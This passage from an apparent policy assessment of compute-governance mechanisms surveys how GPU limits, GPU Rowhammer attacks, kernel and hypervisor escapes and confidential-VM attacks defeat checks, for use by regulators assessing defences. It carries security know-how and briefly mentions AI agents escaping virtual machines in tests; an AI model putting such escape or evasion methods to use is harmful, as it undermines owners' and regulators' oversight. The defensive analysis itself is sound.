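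The hardware reviewer niconiconi measured the restrictions in 2023 in *All GB/s without FLOPS*. Software could use only 8 GB of memory, data moved between the card and the rest of the computer at about 1 GB a second, and the card had no direct link to other GPUs. It ran multiply-add, a combined operation that most numerical software uses heavily, at 0.39 trillion operations a second (TFLOPS). *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) lists 4,480 arithmetic cores running at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second. At two operations per core per cycle, the unrestricted speed would be about 12.6 TFLOPS. Nvidia had therefore cut multiply-add to roughly 3% of its unrestricted speed, not far from the 1% in RAND's proposal for unlicensed GPUs.

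niconiconi avoided much of the restriction without removing it. The card was far less restricted when it multiplied and added in separate steps, so after a two-line change a fluid simulation ran at 90% of the A100's speed. The trick works only for programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory, and rewriting software this way is often impractical. Even so, it shows a weakness in any rule that slows particular instructions. Slowing the whole chip would leave less room for such workarounds.

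niconiconi thought it unlikely that anyone would remove the limits by altering the card's firmware, because Nvidia signs it. Attackers eventually got past the limits without forging a signature. In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a memory-handling flaw in genuine Nvidia start-up code for the GPU's security processor. Software on the host computer could use the flaw to take control of that processor and override the limits, without anyone opening the card, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, presented a software break of the same start-up code in September, helped by a weak key that Nvidia had used for test versions of its firmware. The limits had lasted about five years.

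A free tool soon let ordinary owners apply a software unlock, and a successful physical attack followed in November. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, reported that briefly disturbing the chip's power supply let an attacker change fuse settings that Nvidia had meant to protect. The parts cost about $8 to $10, and a mistake can ruin the card, according to HotHardware's *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (2026). Other owners repeated the physical attack with a cheap hobbyist circuit board. Popular AI (2026), in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX*, described one owner who succeeded after nearly 15 hours with help from AI coding tools, and others who failed.

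The table gives the results for the model that Nvidia sold with 8 GB. FP16 means arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Tensor cores are circuits built for multiplying matrices, and they do most of the arithmetic in AI training.

| | As sold | After the software break | After the physical break | Standard A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards, 64 GB on the other | 40 or 80 GB |
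| Active processor blocks | 70 | 70 | About 120 to 126 | 108 |
| FP16 speed outside the tensor cores | 42 to 50 TFLOPS | 50 TFLOPS | 86 TFLOPS | 72 TFLOPS |

Sources disagree about how much memory the model sold with 10 GB physically has. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* gave up to 80 GB for some of these cards, and King of Computer Media reported that researchers had confirmed 80 GB by writing data to every address and reading it back. However, Kate puts the figure at about 40 GB. Popular AI found that the card could be made to report 80 GB, but that programs hung or gave errors when they used more than about 40 GB. For planning, it is safer to assume about 40 GB.

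King of Computer Media reported that the speed of 32-bit arithmetic rose from 0.39 to 94 TFLOPS, but called this a 31-fold increase, which would give about 12 TFLOPS. That is close to the 12.6 calculated above, so the 94 is probably an error. Krohn's figure of 200 TFLOPS is probably the speed of the tensor cores. Nvidia rates the A100's tensor cores at 312 TFLOPS, and 70 of its 108 processor blocks would provide about 202.

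Kate also said the modified cards were about 1.2 times as fast as an A100. That claim depends on a single benchmark, as the headline of *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) noted. The benchmark measures FP16 speed outside the tensor cores. Nvidia had barely restricted that speed, and the improvement came from switching on more processor blocks. The result doesn't show that a modified card would train an AI model faster than an A100.

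A more important disagreement is about which layer enforced the limits. Krohn concluded that firmware did, while Kate attributed Nvidia's restrictions to fuses. Both can be correct, because a fuse can store a setting that firmware later reads and applies. An attacker who controls the firmware can then override the setting without changing the fuse. The software break recovered 64 GB, but recovering the remaining 16 GB and the extra processor blocks required changing the fuses. A designer who plans to store a rule in fuses therefore also has to specify what reads them and what could override the result.

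Kate also criticised how Nvidia used the fuses. Blowing a fuse is practically irreversible, so a careful design makes every blown fuse tighten a restriction. On the GA100, blowing certain additional fuses loosens restrictions, which made the effect of the physical break permanent.

Nvidia has few ways to repair these cards. It can publish corrected software, but owners can keep the old version, and no update changes how the chip's circuits respond to a disturbed power supply. Kate told Nvidia's security team about the physical flaw before publishing it, and none of these accounts mentions a repair for cards already sold. Used cards sold for $400 to $500 in 2023, and the price passed $1,000 after the software tool appeared, which suggests that buyers expected the breaks to last.

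### The half-speed limit on RTX cards

The third limit applied directly to AI work. The tensor cores in Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards can multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32-bit precision, a method most AI training relies on. Nvidia made GeForce cards do this at half the speed they reach when adding up the results in 16 bits. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* explained that some of Nvidia's more expensive workstation cards use the same chips without the limit. Nvidia disclosed the lower speeds in its specifications.

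In October 2026 independent developers released free programs that removed the limit from RTX 20, 30 and 40 cards. The original program runs with kernel privileges and changes speed settings on the GPU before Nvidia's driver starts, without replacing the firmware or altering the driver. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* called the break a "firmware exploit", but according to TechSpot the limit depended on settings that kernel-level software could change. An administrator can control such a limit even though it takes effect in hardware.

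The improvement varied with the card and the test. Matrix multiplication speed in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, rose 80% on an RTX 3090 Ti, from 87.5 to 157.4 TFLOPS. The RTX 4090's peak rate doubled from 165.6 to 331.6 TFLOPS, but its real matrix workloads ran only 12% to 34% faster. The developer measured gains of 36% to 64% on the RTX 2080 Ti. Chatbots produced text at almost the same speed, because memory limits that task more than arithmetic does. TechSpot expected image generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to benefit most.

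The limit had lasted about eight years on the RTX 20 series, which dates from 2018, and about four on the RTX 40 series. These durations are weak evidence of how hard the limit was to remove, because for much of that time few owners of gaming cards trained AI models, and those who needed full speed could buy a workstation card. By 2026, used RTX 3090s had become popular for running models at home, which gave many more people a reason to look for a way around the limit.

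Nvidia could try to restore the limit with a driver that resets the settings or, if the chips allow it, with signed firmware that locks them. But an owner who is happy with the faster card can decline to install either. The programs do not cover the newer RTX 50 series, and most of them run only on Linux.

### How far the precedent reaches

Owners defeated all three limits with software that others could copy. These cases justify rejecting a design that repeats one of the same mistakes, such as relying on settings that the kernel can change. If hobbyists can defeat a protection, a smuggling group with a budget of $1 billion almost certainly can. The cases don't by themselves show that owners would also defeat a licence check on a data-centre chip.

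The reverse inference, from a limit's survival to its strength, is much weaker, because a limit may also survive when few people have tried to break it. The half-speed limit lasted longest of the three even though kernel-level software could switch it off, while the RTX 3060's more elaborate handshake lasted 18 days. Years without a public break are therefore evidence of a proposal's security only if capable people spent those years attacking it.

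The three cases are also a biased sample, because successful breaks usually attract more attention than failed attempts. Some of the CMP 170HX's restrictions resisted the software break. According to King of Computer Media, Pry found no way to raise the card's connection to the computer to the third-generation standard, but described this as "no method found" rather than proof that none existed. Five months later, Kate published test results from a physically modified card running at that standard.

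Differences in hardware also weaken the comparison. The GA100 dates from 2020, and gaming cards do not need the H100's protections for shared cloud servers. But newer data-centre chips still depend on privileged firmware from Nvidia. According to King of Computer Media, Pry's paper warns that a similar flaw could undermine confidential computing on the H100 and its successor, Blackwell. Pry demonstrated the attack on a mining card, which does not show that it works on the newer chips, but the warning is a reason to examine their firmware.

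Nvidia also used the limits for a different purpose, to sell similar chips at different prices, so it only needed to deter most buyers while a product was on sale. A data-centre company has little reason to buy unsupported cards that may fail, so the occasional modified card cost Nvidia little. An export regulator has to deal with the buyers who will put up with the inconvenience. It could also require protections that these cards lacked, such as a licence that expires or a report that an outside party checks. These cases show what owners can do when nobody monitors them, but not how often a regulator would catch them.

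However, data-centre chips would attract attackers with far more money and offer them a far larger reward. The people who broke these limits were mostly hobbyists, independent researchers and a mining software company. Kate's method used about $10 of parts on a card that sold for as little as $250, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so an attacker could afford to spend much more on each chip.

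The physical break also gives a rough idea of whether such attacks could scale, a point on which Ansari disagrees with Petrie and Aarne. If every card took the 15 hours that one hobbyist needed, 10,000 cards would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 people working for a year. A group with $1 billion could easily afford that. The hobbyist probably spent much of the time learning, so later cards should go faster, but failed attempts would add to the total. Nobody has published a comparable figure for an H100, which may be more resistant to this kind of disturbance or not vulnerable to it at all.

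## Assessing the kernel and the device driver

The half-speed limit on Nvidia's gaming cards failed because a program with kernel privileges could change the settings behind it. Other rules fail the same way if they depend on something the kernel controls. An assessor therefore needs to know which parts of a rule the kernel can reach, and whether the people the rule restricts already control the kernel.

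### What control of the kernel gives an attacker

Much of a GPU's driver runs inside the kernel. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, explain that Nvidia's driver allocates the GPU's memory, submits work to the chip, moves data in and out, and keeps programs out of each other's memory. Someone who controls the kernel can therefore read or change everything the driver handles. The researchers patched the open-source version of Nvidia's driver to reveal where it stored certain tables.

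An attacker who controls the kernel can immediately defeat a licence check in the driver. A usage log on the server also fails, because the attacker can stop it, edit it or fill it with invented jobs. Software that reports a location gets the server's network address and time from the kernel, so the attacker can make it report any country. If the server sends each log entry to the regulator as soon as it is written, the attacker can't change the entries already sent, but can still falsify every later one.

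A check in signed GPU firmware still works when an attacker controls the kernel, because that control does not give them the maker's signing key. A timed location check also still works, as long as the chip's own key stays inside the chip.

These checks can still go wrong if they rely on information from the kernel. The kernel sends commands to the firmware, chooses the GPU's work and can cut the GPU off from the network. Suppose a firmware meter counts operations correctly but relies on the driver to label each job as training or ordinary use. An attacker could change the labels without tampering with the meter.

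An owner can do all of this without an exploit, and a customer who rents a whole physical server usually can too. An assessor therefore doesn't need to look for kernel flaws before rejecting a driver check that is meant to restrict either of them.

Kernel security matters when the person a rule restricts is not the machine's administrator. For example, a cloud provider might limit what foreign customers can train, or an AI company might rely on the kernel to keep a model's weights from staff who can only run jobs. An honest owner also needs protection from a tenant who could falsify the owner's records. A dishonest owner might welcome a known kernel weakness, because it could blame a gap in its logs on an unidentified tenant.

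### How Rowhammer works

Attackers often take control of a kernel by exploiting programming mistakes, which the maker can fix with an update. Rowhammer is harder to fix because it exploits a weakness in the memory chips.

DRAM, the main type of computer memory, stores each bit as an electric charge. The charges leak, so the memory has to refresh each row of bits many times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charges in nearby rows. If a program opens a row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. The program never writes to that row, so the usual checks on memory access don't stop the attack. Unlike probing the memory with instruments, the attack needs no physical contact.

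Newer memory tends to be easier to disturb because its cells are smaller and closer together. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the first bit flip took about 139,000 row openings in DDR3 memory and 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. On the GPUs they tested, the typical figure was about 11,000. Memory makers have added a defence called target row refresh, which looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overload it by opening many decoy rows as well.

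A bit flip in a page table can be much more useful to an attacker than a random flip, which usually just damages some data. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and page tables translate these into physical locations. The driver writes the GPU's page tables and so decides which memory each program can access. Nvidia GPUs keep these tables in the same memory chips as users' data, so Rowhammer can reach them.

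If a bit flips in the location part of a page-table entry, the entry points somewhere else. An attacker tries to make it point to another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program can then edit that table to give itself access to all of the GPU's memory. Each entry also specifies whether its address is in the GPU's memory or the server's main memory, so the program may also be able to reach the kernel.

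Few bit flips land in a suitable place, and Hu and colleagues could use about 9% of theirs. At that rate, the eight flips found in the first GPU study would have yielded less than one usable flip on average. The number of flips therefore matters a great deal, and it rose enormously in later studies.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

*GPUHammer* (2025), by researchers at the University of Toronto, was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a discrete Nvidia GPU. It used an RTX A6000, an Ampere-generation workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory. Flipping one bit in the weights of an image-recognition model cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. The attacker could corrupt another user's data on the same GPU but gained no new privileges.

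The researchers had left error-correcting code (ECC) memory off, which is the default on many systems. ECC stores extra check bits and uses them to repair small errors. Enabling it stopped the attack, and Nvidia had advised owners to do so in July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

Two attacks that became public by early April 2026 went much further. Hu and colleagues produced flips on 16 of 17 A6000s, but on none of eight cards from the newer Ada generation. Their unprivileged program gained read and write access to all of the server's main memory in about a minute on average. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the RTX 3060, a common gaming card, and obtained root, which is full administrator control of the operating system. According to Schneier on Security, they counted 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on a second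 one.

Both attacks needed ECC to be off. They also needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). With the IOMMU on, a GPU with corrupted page tables should be unable to reach most of main memory, so switching it on looked like a second good defence.

GPUBreach, which the Toronto group announced on 3 April, obtained root on an A6000 with the IOMMU on and ECC off. The IOMMU worked as intended, but the driver has to leave some areas of main memory open so that the GPU can send it messages. The researchers used the compromised GPU to put false values in one of these areas. The driver used the values without checking that they were within bounds, which let the researchers overwrite kernel memory. The same flaws could be exploited in driver versions from 545 to 580. Lin, Yan and colleagues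 also confirmed this stage on the L4, a server card, by simulating the bit flips they could not produce there.

The remaining advice was to turn on ECC, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated it in August. Its method opens the rows neighbouring the target far more often than the decoy rows. With ECC off, it produced between 72,768 and 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, on four Ampere workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000).

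With that many flips, several can land in the same small block of memory. The researchers concluded that Nvidia's ECC protects each 16-byte block separately. It corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three flips can look like a single flip in a different bit. The ECC then changes that fourth bit and records a successful correction. On an A6000 with both ECC and the IOMMU on, the researchers found one of these undetected errors and used it to gain root access.

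They also obtained root from two-bit errors, which ECC detects but cannot correct. The GPU shuts down after such an error, but programs already running on it can use the corrupted data for a few milliseconds first. This version worked only with the IOMMU off.

| Attack | Cards with flips | ECC | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Damage to another user's data |
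| GDDRHammer (2026) | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | Off | Off | Access to all GPU and main memory |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Root |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root |
| GPUThor (2026), silent error | RTX A6000 | On | On | Root |
| GPUThor (2026), detected error | RTX A6000 | On | Off | Root |

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers showed this only for the A6000. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them enable ECC.

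ECC still made the attack much slower. With ECC off, the researchers needed about a minute on each card to find a suitable flip and use it. With it on, they needed four days to find suitable errors on the A6000 and then less than two minutes to attack. That delay is a serious obstacle for somebody with brief access, but not for a customer who rents the machine for months.

Nvidia's revised guidance, issued in August, recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together and doesn't treat ECC as a complete fix, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research. Nvidia also says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the demonstrated route into the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because the silent-error attack worked with the IOMMU on. Silent errors seem to be rare. The researchers found only one across four banks (sections of memory),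 compared with 94 detected errors, 26 of which were suitable for an attack. But an A6000 has 384 banks, so a patient attacker could search many more.

### Data-centre memory

All the published bit flips came from cards with GDDR6. The main chips for training large models, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and Lin, Qu and colleagues found none on an A30 with HBM2. Nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer attack on an H100, which has HBM3. The GPUThor tests also found no flips on the A10, L4 and L40, which are server cards with GDDR6, so the type of memory alone doesn't show whether a card is vulnerable.

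These results are encouraging but don't show that HBM is immune. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that HBM2 chips are susceptible to Rowhammer. HBM3 and GDDR7 have ECC inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips from a tester without preventing larger errors. Researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5, a current type of main memory. *GPUHammer* notes that memory chips of the same type can differ in how easily they flip, so a test of one card is weak evidence about a whole fleet.

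The A6000's history is another reason for caution. The known rate on that model rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to 114,488 in about a year because researchers learned to attack the memory more effectively. A "no flips" result from 2025 therefore mainly shows that the 2025 methods failed. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, Nvidia's July 2025 notice indicated that Rowhammer may affect GPUs from its Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations. Planners should treat HBM as memory that nobody has yet broken on a GPU, and rules should not depend on it staying unbroken.

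### Defences and their limits

Moving the check below the kernel is the only defence here that can enforce a rule against the hardware's owner. Enforcement then depends on the firmware and the chip's start-up process, which need their own assessment. The designer also has to protect the data that the check uses. If firmware keeps a usage count or a licence record in the GPU's ordinary memory, a program that has taken over the page tables might be able to change it. The five attacks targeted model weights, page tables and driver data, so this is untested. Keeping the count inside the processor would reduce the risk, as would using a message authentication code, a short value computed with a secret key that reveals any change to the data.

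The server owner's kernel or hypervisor configures the IOMMU, so the IOMMU does not protect a governance rule from the owner. It is still worth requiring where tenants are the threat, because it blocks the simplest route from a corrupted GPU into the server's main memory. OSG advises administrators to verify that the IOMMU is switched on and actively restricting devices.

*GPUHammer* measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine-learning tasks with ECC turned on, and ECC also takes up about 6% of the card's memory. This gives providers a reason to leave it off, and *GPUBreach* found two cloud companies that did so by default. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) adds that tenants can often disable it. Stronger codes could correct more errors, but would probably need more memory and slow the card further.

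Administrators can also watch the error counts, because a sudden rise may reveal an attack. However, Nvidia's counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and an owner who controls the kernel can falsify the reported count. An owner can also use memory errors to explain missing chips. A card qualifies for replacement as defective after enough uncorrectable errors, and GPUThor brought an A6000 to that point within 18 hours. Petrie and Aarne warned that a company might report tampered devices as "lost", and it could report them as faulty too. A regulator should therefore inspect a supposedly defective chip before removing it from the register.

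A better driver would have blocked GPUBreach's route into the kernel. The driver read more than a dozen values from an area that the GPU can write to, and it didn't check them. The version for developers had checks on some of these values, but Nvidia's build process removed those checks from the released version. A memory-safe programming language such as Rust normally adds bounds checks automatically, so a similar mistake would be more likely to cause a crash than to give an attacker control. A smaller driver would also leave less code to check, but if Nvidia shrinks it by moving work into the GSP's firmware, some of the mistakes will move there too. Neither change would stop an attacker from corrupting the GPU's own page tables.

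Updates can help with that problem even though they can't repair the memory. Nvidia could change the driver so that page tables are never next to users' data, or so that the tables' positions are unpredictable. Hu and colleagues caution that rows with distant addresses can be physical neighbours, so the driver would need to know the memory's physical layout.

Fast patching matters more once attack code is public. The code for GDDRHammer and GPUBreach already is, and The Next Web reported a release date of 15 November for GPUThor's. Administrators also have to know about a flaw before they can patch it. OSG reported that GPUThor has no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, so a tool that looks for unpatched flaws by CVE number may miss it.

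Giving each tenant a separate machine prevents one tenant from damaging another's data. The Hacker News reported that GPUThor advises against sharing a GPU between tenants. But the attacks that gained root also work on a machine with only one user. An attacker with root could take control of a usage meter kept on the customer's machine, so the provider should keep the meter and its logs elsewhere. GPUThor attacked GPUs connected directly to the host, and whether a virtual machine would contain the attack depends on the hypervisor.

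Operators can also divide an Nvidia GPU into isolated partitions or run it in confidential mode. *GPUHammer* predicts that both features would block its attack on other tenants but tests neither. Lin, Yan and colleagues list the effect of each on GPUBreach as "Unknown".

A lasting fix has to come from the hardware. Newer memory standards include ways to count how often a program opens each row, or to give the memory extra time to refresh during heavy use. However, these features may be inactive in a product that follows the standard. Hu and colleagues cite studies that found processors using DDR5 did not use the extra refreshes at all.

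### Questions for the assessor

The first two questions apply to every rule. The other questions matter most when a tenant or an outsider has to gain control of the kernel.

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Who can replace the kernel and driver? | The company that the rule restrains, while the check is in the driver |
| Which facts does the rule get from the kernel? | The time, location, amount of use or type of job, with no independent source |
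| Where does the check keep its data? | In ordinary GPU memory, with only page tables to protect it |
| What memory does the GPU have, and who has tested it? | GDDR6 on an Ampere workstation card, or a short test of one card with old methods |
| Are ECC and the IOMMU on, and who can turn them off? | "They are on by default", or the only proof is a report from the owner's kernel |
| Does the driver check what the GPU sends it? | Only in the developers' version, or nobody has reviewed it |
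| How soon must an owner install a fix? | There is no deadline, or the GPU still works fully with the old driver |
| Where does a cloud provider keep its meter and logs? | On the machine that the customer is using |
| What happens to a chip with repeated memory errors? | The owner can write it off without an inspection |

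## Assessing the hypervisor

The virtual machines that a hypervisor runs are called guests, and the server they run on is the host. A customer who takes over a guest's kernel, by Rowhammer or any other means, should still control only that guest.

The checks an assessor needs to make depend on who runs the hypervisor. A cloud provider can enforce limits or metering on its customers from the hypervisor, and the main threat is a customer who breaks out of a guest. When the rules restrict the provider itself, or a company that owns its servers, the adversary controls the hypervisor and can replace it. Enforcement then has to run in a confidential virtual machine or on the GPU, where the hypervisor should have no control over it. Patching records and break-out tests are useful evidence only when a provider is enforcing rules on its customers, because an adversary who runs the hypervisor has no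 need to break out of a guest.

### When the provider enforces the rule

The hypervisor controls which GPUs a guest gets, how long it keeps them, and which other machines it can reach. A provider can use this to limit how many GPUs a foreign customer gets or to record GPU-hours. Measuring what the GPUs compute is harder, because providers usually give a guest direct access to its GPUs for speed. The guest's own driver sends the commands, so the host has a record of which GPUs the guest was assigned but not of what they computed.

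A customer who escapes the virtual machine and gains write access to the host's memory could lift the cap, edit the usage log or charge the work to somebody else. Read access is enough to steal another customer's model weights, or a key that the host uses to sign its usage reports.

Many clouds use KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. In October and November 2026, researchers disclosed three flaws that gave a guest some access to a Linux host.

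The widest access on a live service came from CVE-2026-99312, a flaw in KVM's support for nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. KVM confines each guest with a table that translates the guest's memory addresses into the host's real ones. After one kind of reset, the processor kept using a pointer to memory that the kernel had freed. A guest could fill that memory with false table entries and so reach any part of the host's memory. Researchers from Terra Security read about 127 GB from a server at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). The attack required root access in the guest, an AMD host and nested virtualisation switched on.

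PwnEscape needed no unusual configuration. The flaw was in the Linux kernel's networking code, which handles the packets a guest sends. Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found it during a security challenge run by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and runs customers' code in small virtual machines. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), each packet from a guest on Vercel's live service could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. Copying 127 GB would therefore take roughly four billion packets, making this leak much slower than the one at DigitalOcean. On Yibelo's own machines, set up to match Vercel's, the same flaw gave administrator control of the host.

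The third flaw, Vghost, was in vhost, the part of Linux that speeds up virtual network cards and similar devices. The kernel recorded that it had checked a region of memory, and kept relying on that record after the region had changed. The more serious consequence was that ordinary users of the host could become root. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026), a guest could exploit the flaw only if the host placed its virtual devices behind a virtual IOMMU and used a particular caching mode. The guest could then take control of QEMU, the host program that runs the virtual machine.

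| | CVE-2026-99312 | PwnEscape | Vghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration the guest needed | AMD host with nested virtualisation on | Nothing unusual | Virtual IOMMU and a particular caching mode |
| Result on a live service | Read about 127 GB of host memory | Read host memory, about 32 bytes a packet | None reported |
| Result in a laboratory | Wrote 32 chosen bytes to the host kernel's memory | Crashed the host; gained root on it | Took control of QEMU |
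| Repair | KVM now resets the pointer | A new check on packets, which its author called partial | The kernel now clears the old record |

Both live demonstrations read data but did not alter it. For CVE-2026-99312, this was probably due more to caution than to a limit of the flaw, because Terra's researchers ran the write test on their own server, where it could not harm other customers. An assessor should therefore assume that a guest on a vulnerable host could have altered a meter as well as read it. Vercel said that no report in its challenge showed anyone reading customers' files or secrets.

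Published severity scores are a poor guide for assessing the hypervisor. The Linux kernel team rated CVE-2026-99312 at 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave it a preliminary 5.6 and listed only denial of service as its effect. The test at DigitalOcean contradicts Red Hat's assessment.

There are no reports of anyone using these flaws outside research. Attacks using CVE-2026-99312 could have gone unnoticed, however, because the flaw was in the kernel for almost four years and no guidance exists for detecting past attempts. A provider that ran vulnerable hosts during that time could not prove from the hosts alone that its usage records were accurate. It would need a second record kept on another system, such as the log of the scheduler that assigns GPUs to customers.

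### The intrusion at NHN Cloud

On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, published a notice about an intrusion. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹* (이, 2026) quotes the company confirming that an outsider had gained unauthorised access and installed malware.

The attacker exploited a flaw in an Nvidia GPU driver to get into a container, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026). A container isolates a program but shares the host's kernel, so it offers weaker separation than a virtual machine. Malware was later found on some hypervisors, and customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor communicated with an outside system. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, which summarises a Chinese state television report, puts the first attempt at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November.

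Nobody has explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. The Chinese summary describes the driver flaws as the way in, but KBY Technologies points out that the notice, as other outlets reported it, doesn't describe the route. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) adds that NHN Cloud disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool. The attacker may therefore have used stolen management access, rather than a second flaw, for part of the route. Nvidia had disclosed five serious driver flaws on 30 September, but it is unknown whether the attacker used any of them.

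Accounts of the damage also differ. According to a headline for *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026), NHN Cloud said that nobody stole any data. The other reports support only the weaker claim that the company had not confirmed a leak of personal data.

Although the attacker's route is unknown, the attacker could have reached a usage meter on one of those hypervisors, and NHN Cloud confirmed the breach six days after the first known attempt. A regulator that relies on a provider's meter should require prompt notice of any intrusion on the hosts and should treat the records from that period as unreliable. The provider's management tools also belong to the trusted computing base, because whoever controls them may be able to control every hypervisor without escaping from a guest.

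### How AI changes the search for flaws

People searching for such flaws now have much better tools. Yibelo used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine for PwnEscape, while the team directed the investigation and tested promising results on real kernels. AI agents have also escaped from virtual machines in tests.

Several of the flaws found with the help of AI were very old. The security firm Nebula Security credits its AI platform with finding GhostLock, a flaw from 2011 that can also let an attacker out of a container (Linux Journal, *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*). Another AI tool helped to identify Copy Fail, which had given users a way to become root since 2017 (*A critical Linux kernel vulnerability that remained hidden for nine years*). Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Code to find several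 kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, one of them 23 years old. He had never found a flaw of that kind before (*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*).

Finding vulnerabilities also takes less skill than it used to. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reported in July that Lee Jia Jie, an intern doing Linux kernel research for the first time, used AI to help find a flaw that gives root access.

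These discoveries weaken the common argument that old code is safe because somebody would have found any serious flaw by now. Recent changes are no safer. A 2022 security fix introduced CVE-2026-99312, and Vghost came from two changes made three years apart, each reasonable on its own. An audit therefore applies to only one version of the code, and an assessor should ask how the provider checks later ones.

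Better tools help defenders only on machines that receive the fixes. A cloud provider with many customers has good reasons to patch quickly, and DigitalOcean patched its fleet without any action from customers. An owner trying to evade a rule has an incentive not to patch, and every published fix reveals a flaw that the owner can still exploit on unpatched machines. Most of these discoveries were in Linux, whose source code anyone can read. Closed firmware should be harder to search, though LAPSUS$'s theft of Nvidia's source code shows that it may not stay closed.

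Providers can offer rewards to get capable people to test their hypervisors. The researchers reported CVE-2026-99312 through DigitalOcean's reward programme, and Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported a single payment of $250,000 for an earlier KVM escape, Januscape. Vercel refused to pay for theoretical findings in its challenge and wrote that "we need to see the boundary break". A regulator could ask for the results of such a programme, including how many people took part and what they failed to break. The payments also give a rough idea of what an escape costs, and a group with a budget of $1 billion could outbid any of these programmes.

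### When the owner runs the hypervisor

The hypervisor still schedules a confidential virtual machine, supplies its memory and connects its devices. The main published attacks abuse these functions, and all of them need only software.

#### Injected interrupts

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor pause its current program and run code to handle an event, such as the arrival of a network packet. Virtual devices need interrupts too, so the hypervisor must be able to send them to a guest. A hostile hypervisor can send an interrupt that no real device would produce at that moment.

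Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in April 2024 with an attack called Heckler, which worked on both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. The injected interrupt made the guest's kernel change a value that the running program was using. With the right timing, this turned a failed login into a successful one and let the researchers into the guest without breaking its encryption. A licence check inside the guest could be vulnerable in the same way, since the program also has to hold its yes-or-no result somewhere.

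Linux developers responded by having confidential guests block or check that interrupt. AMD processors also have modes that restrict which interrupts a hypervisor may inject, but a guest benefits only if its kernel supports them. An assessor should therefore ask which kernel runs inside the guest and whether the attestation report covers it.

#### Manipulated memory mappings

The hypervisor controls the table that translates a guest's addresses into real memory locations. In the first version of AMD's technology, it could change that table while the guest was running. The memory stayed encrypted, but the guest could not detect that an address now pointed to a different location.

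In May 2018 researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute, used this to extract a guest's secrets in an attack called SEVered. They redirected the memory of a web server inside the guest so that the server answered ordinary requests with other parts of the guest's memory. The processor decrypted the data because a legitimate program was reading it.

AMD's fix was SEV-SNP, a new generation of the technology introduced with its 2021 server processors. It adds a table that records which guest owns each block of memory and the guest address assigned to that block. The processor checks the table and blocks any mapping that doesn't match. Older processors lack the table and no update can add it, so a rule that depends on a confidential virtual machine has to exclude those processors by model.

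#### Corrupted ownership tables

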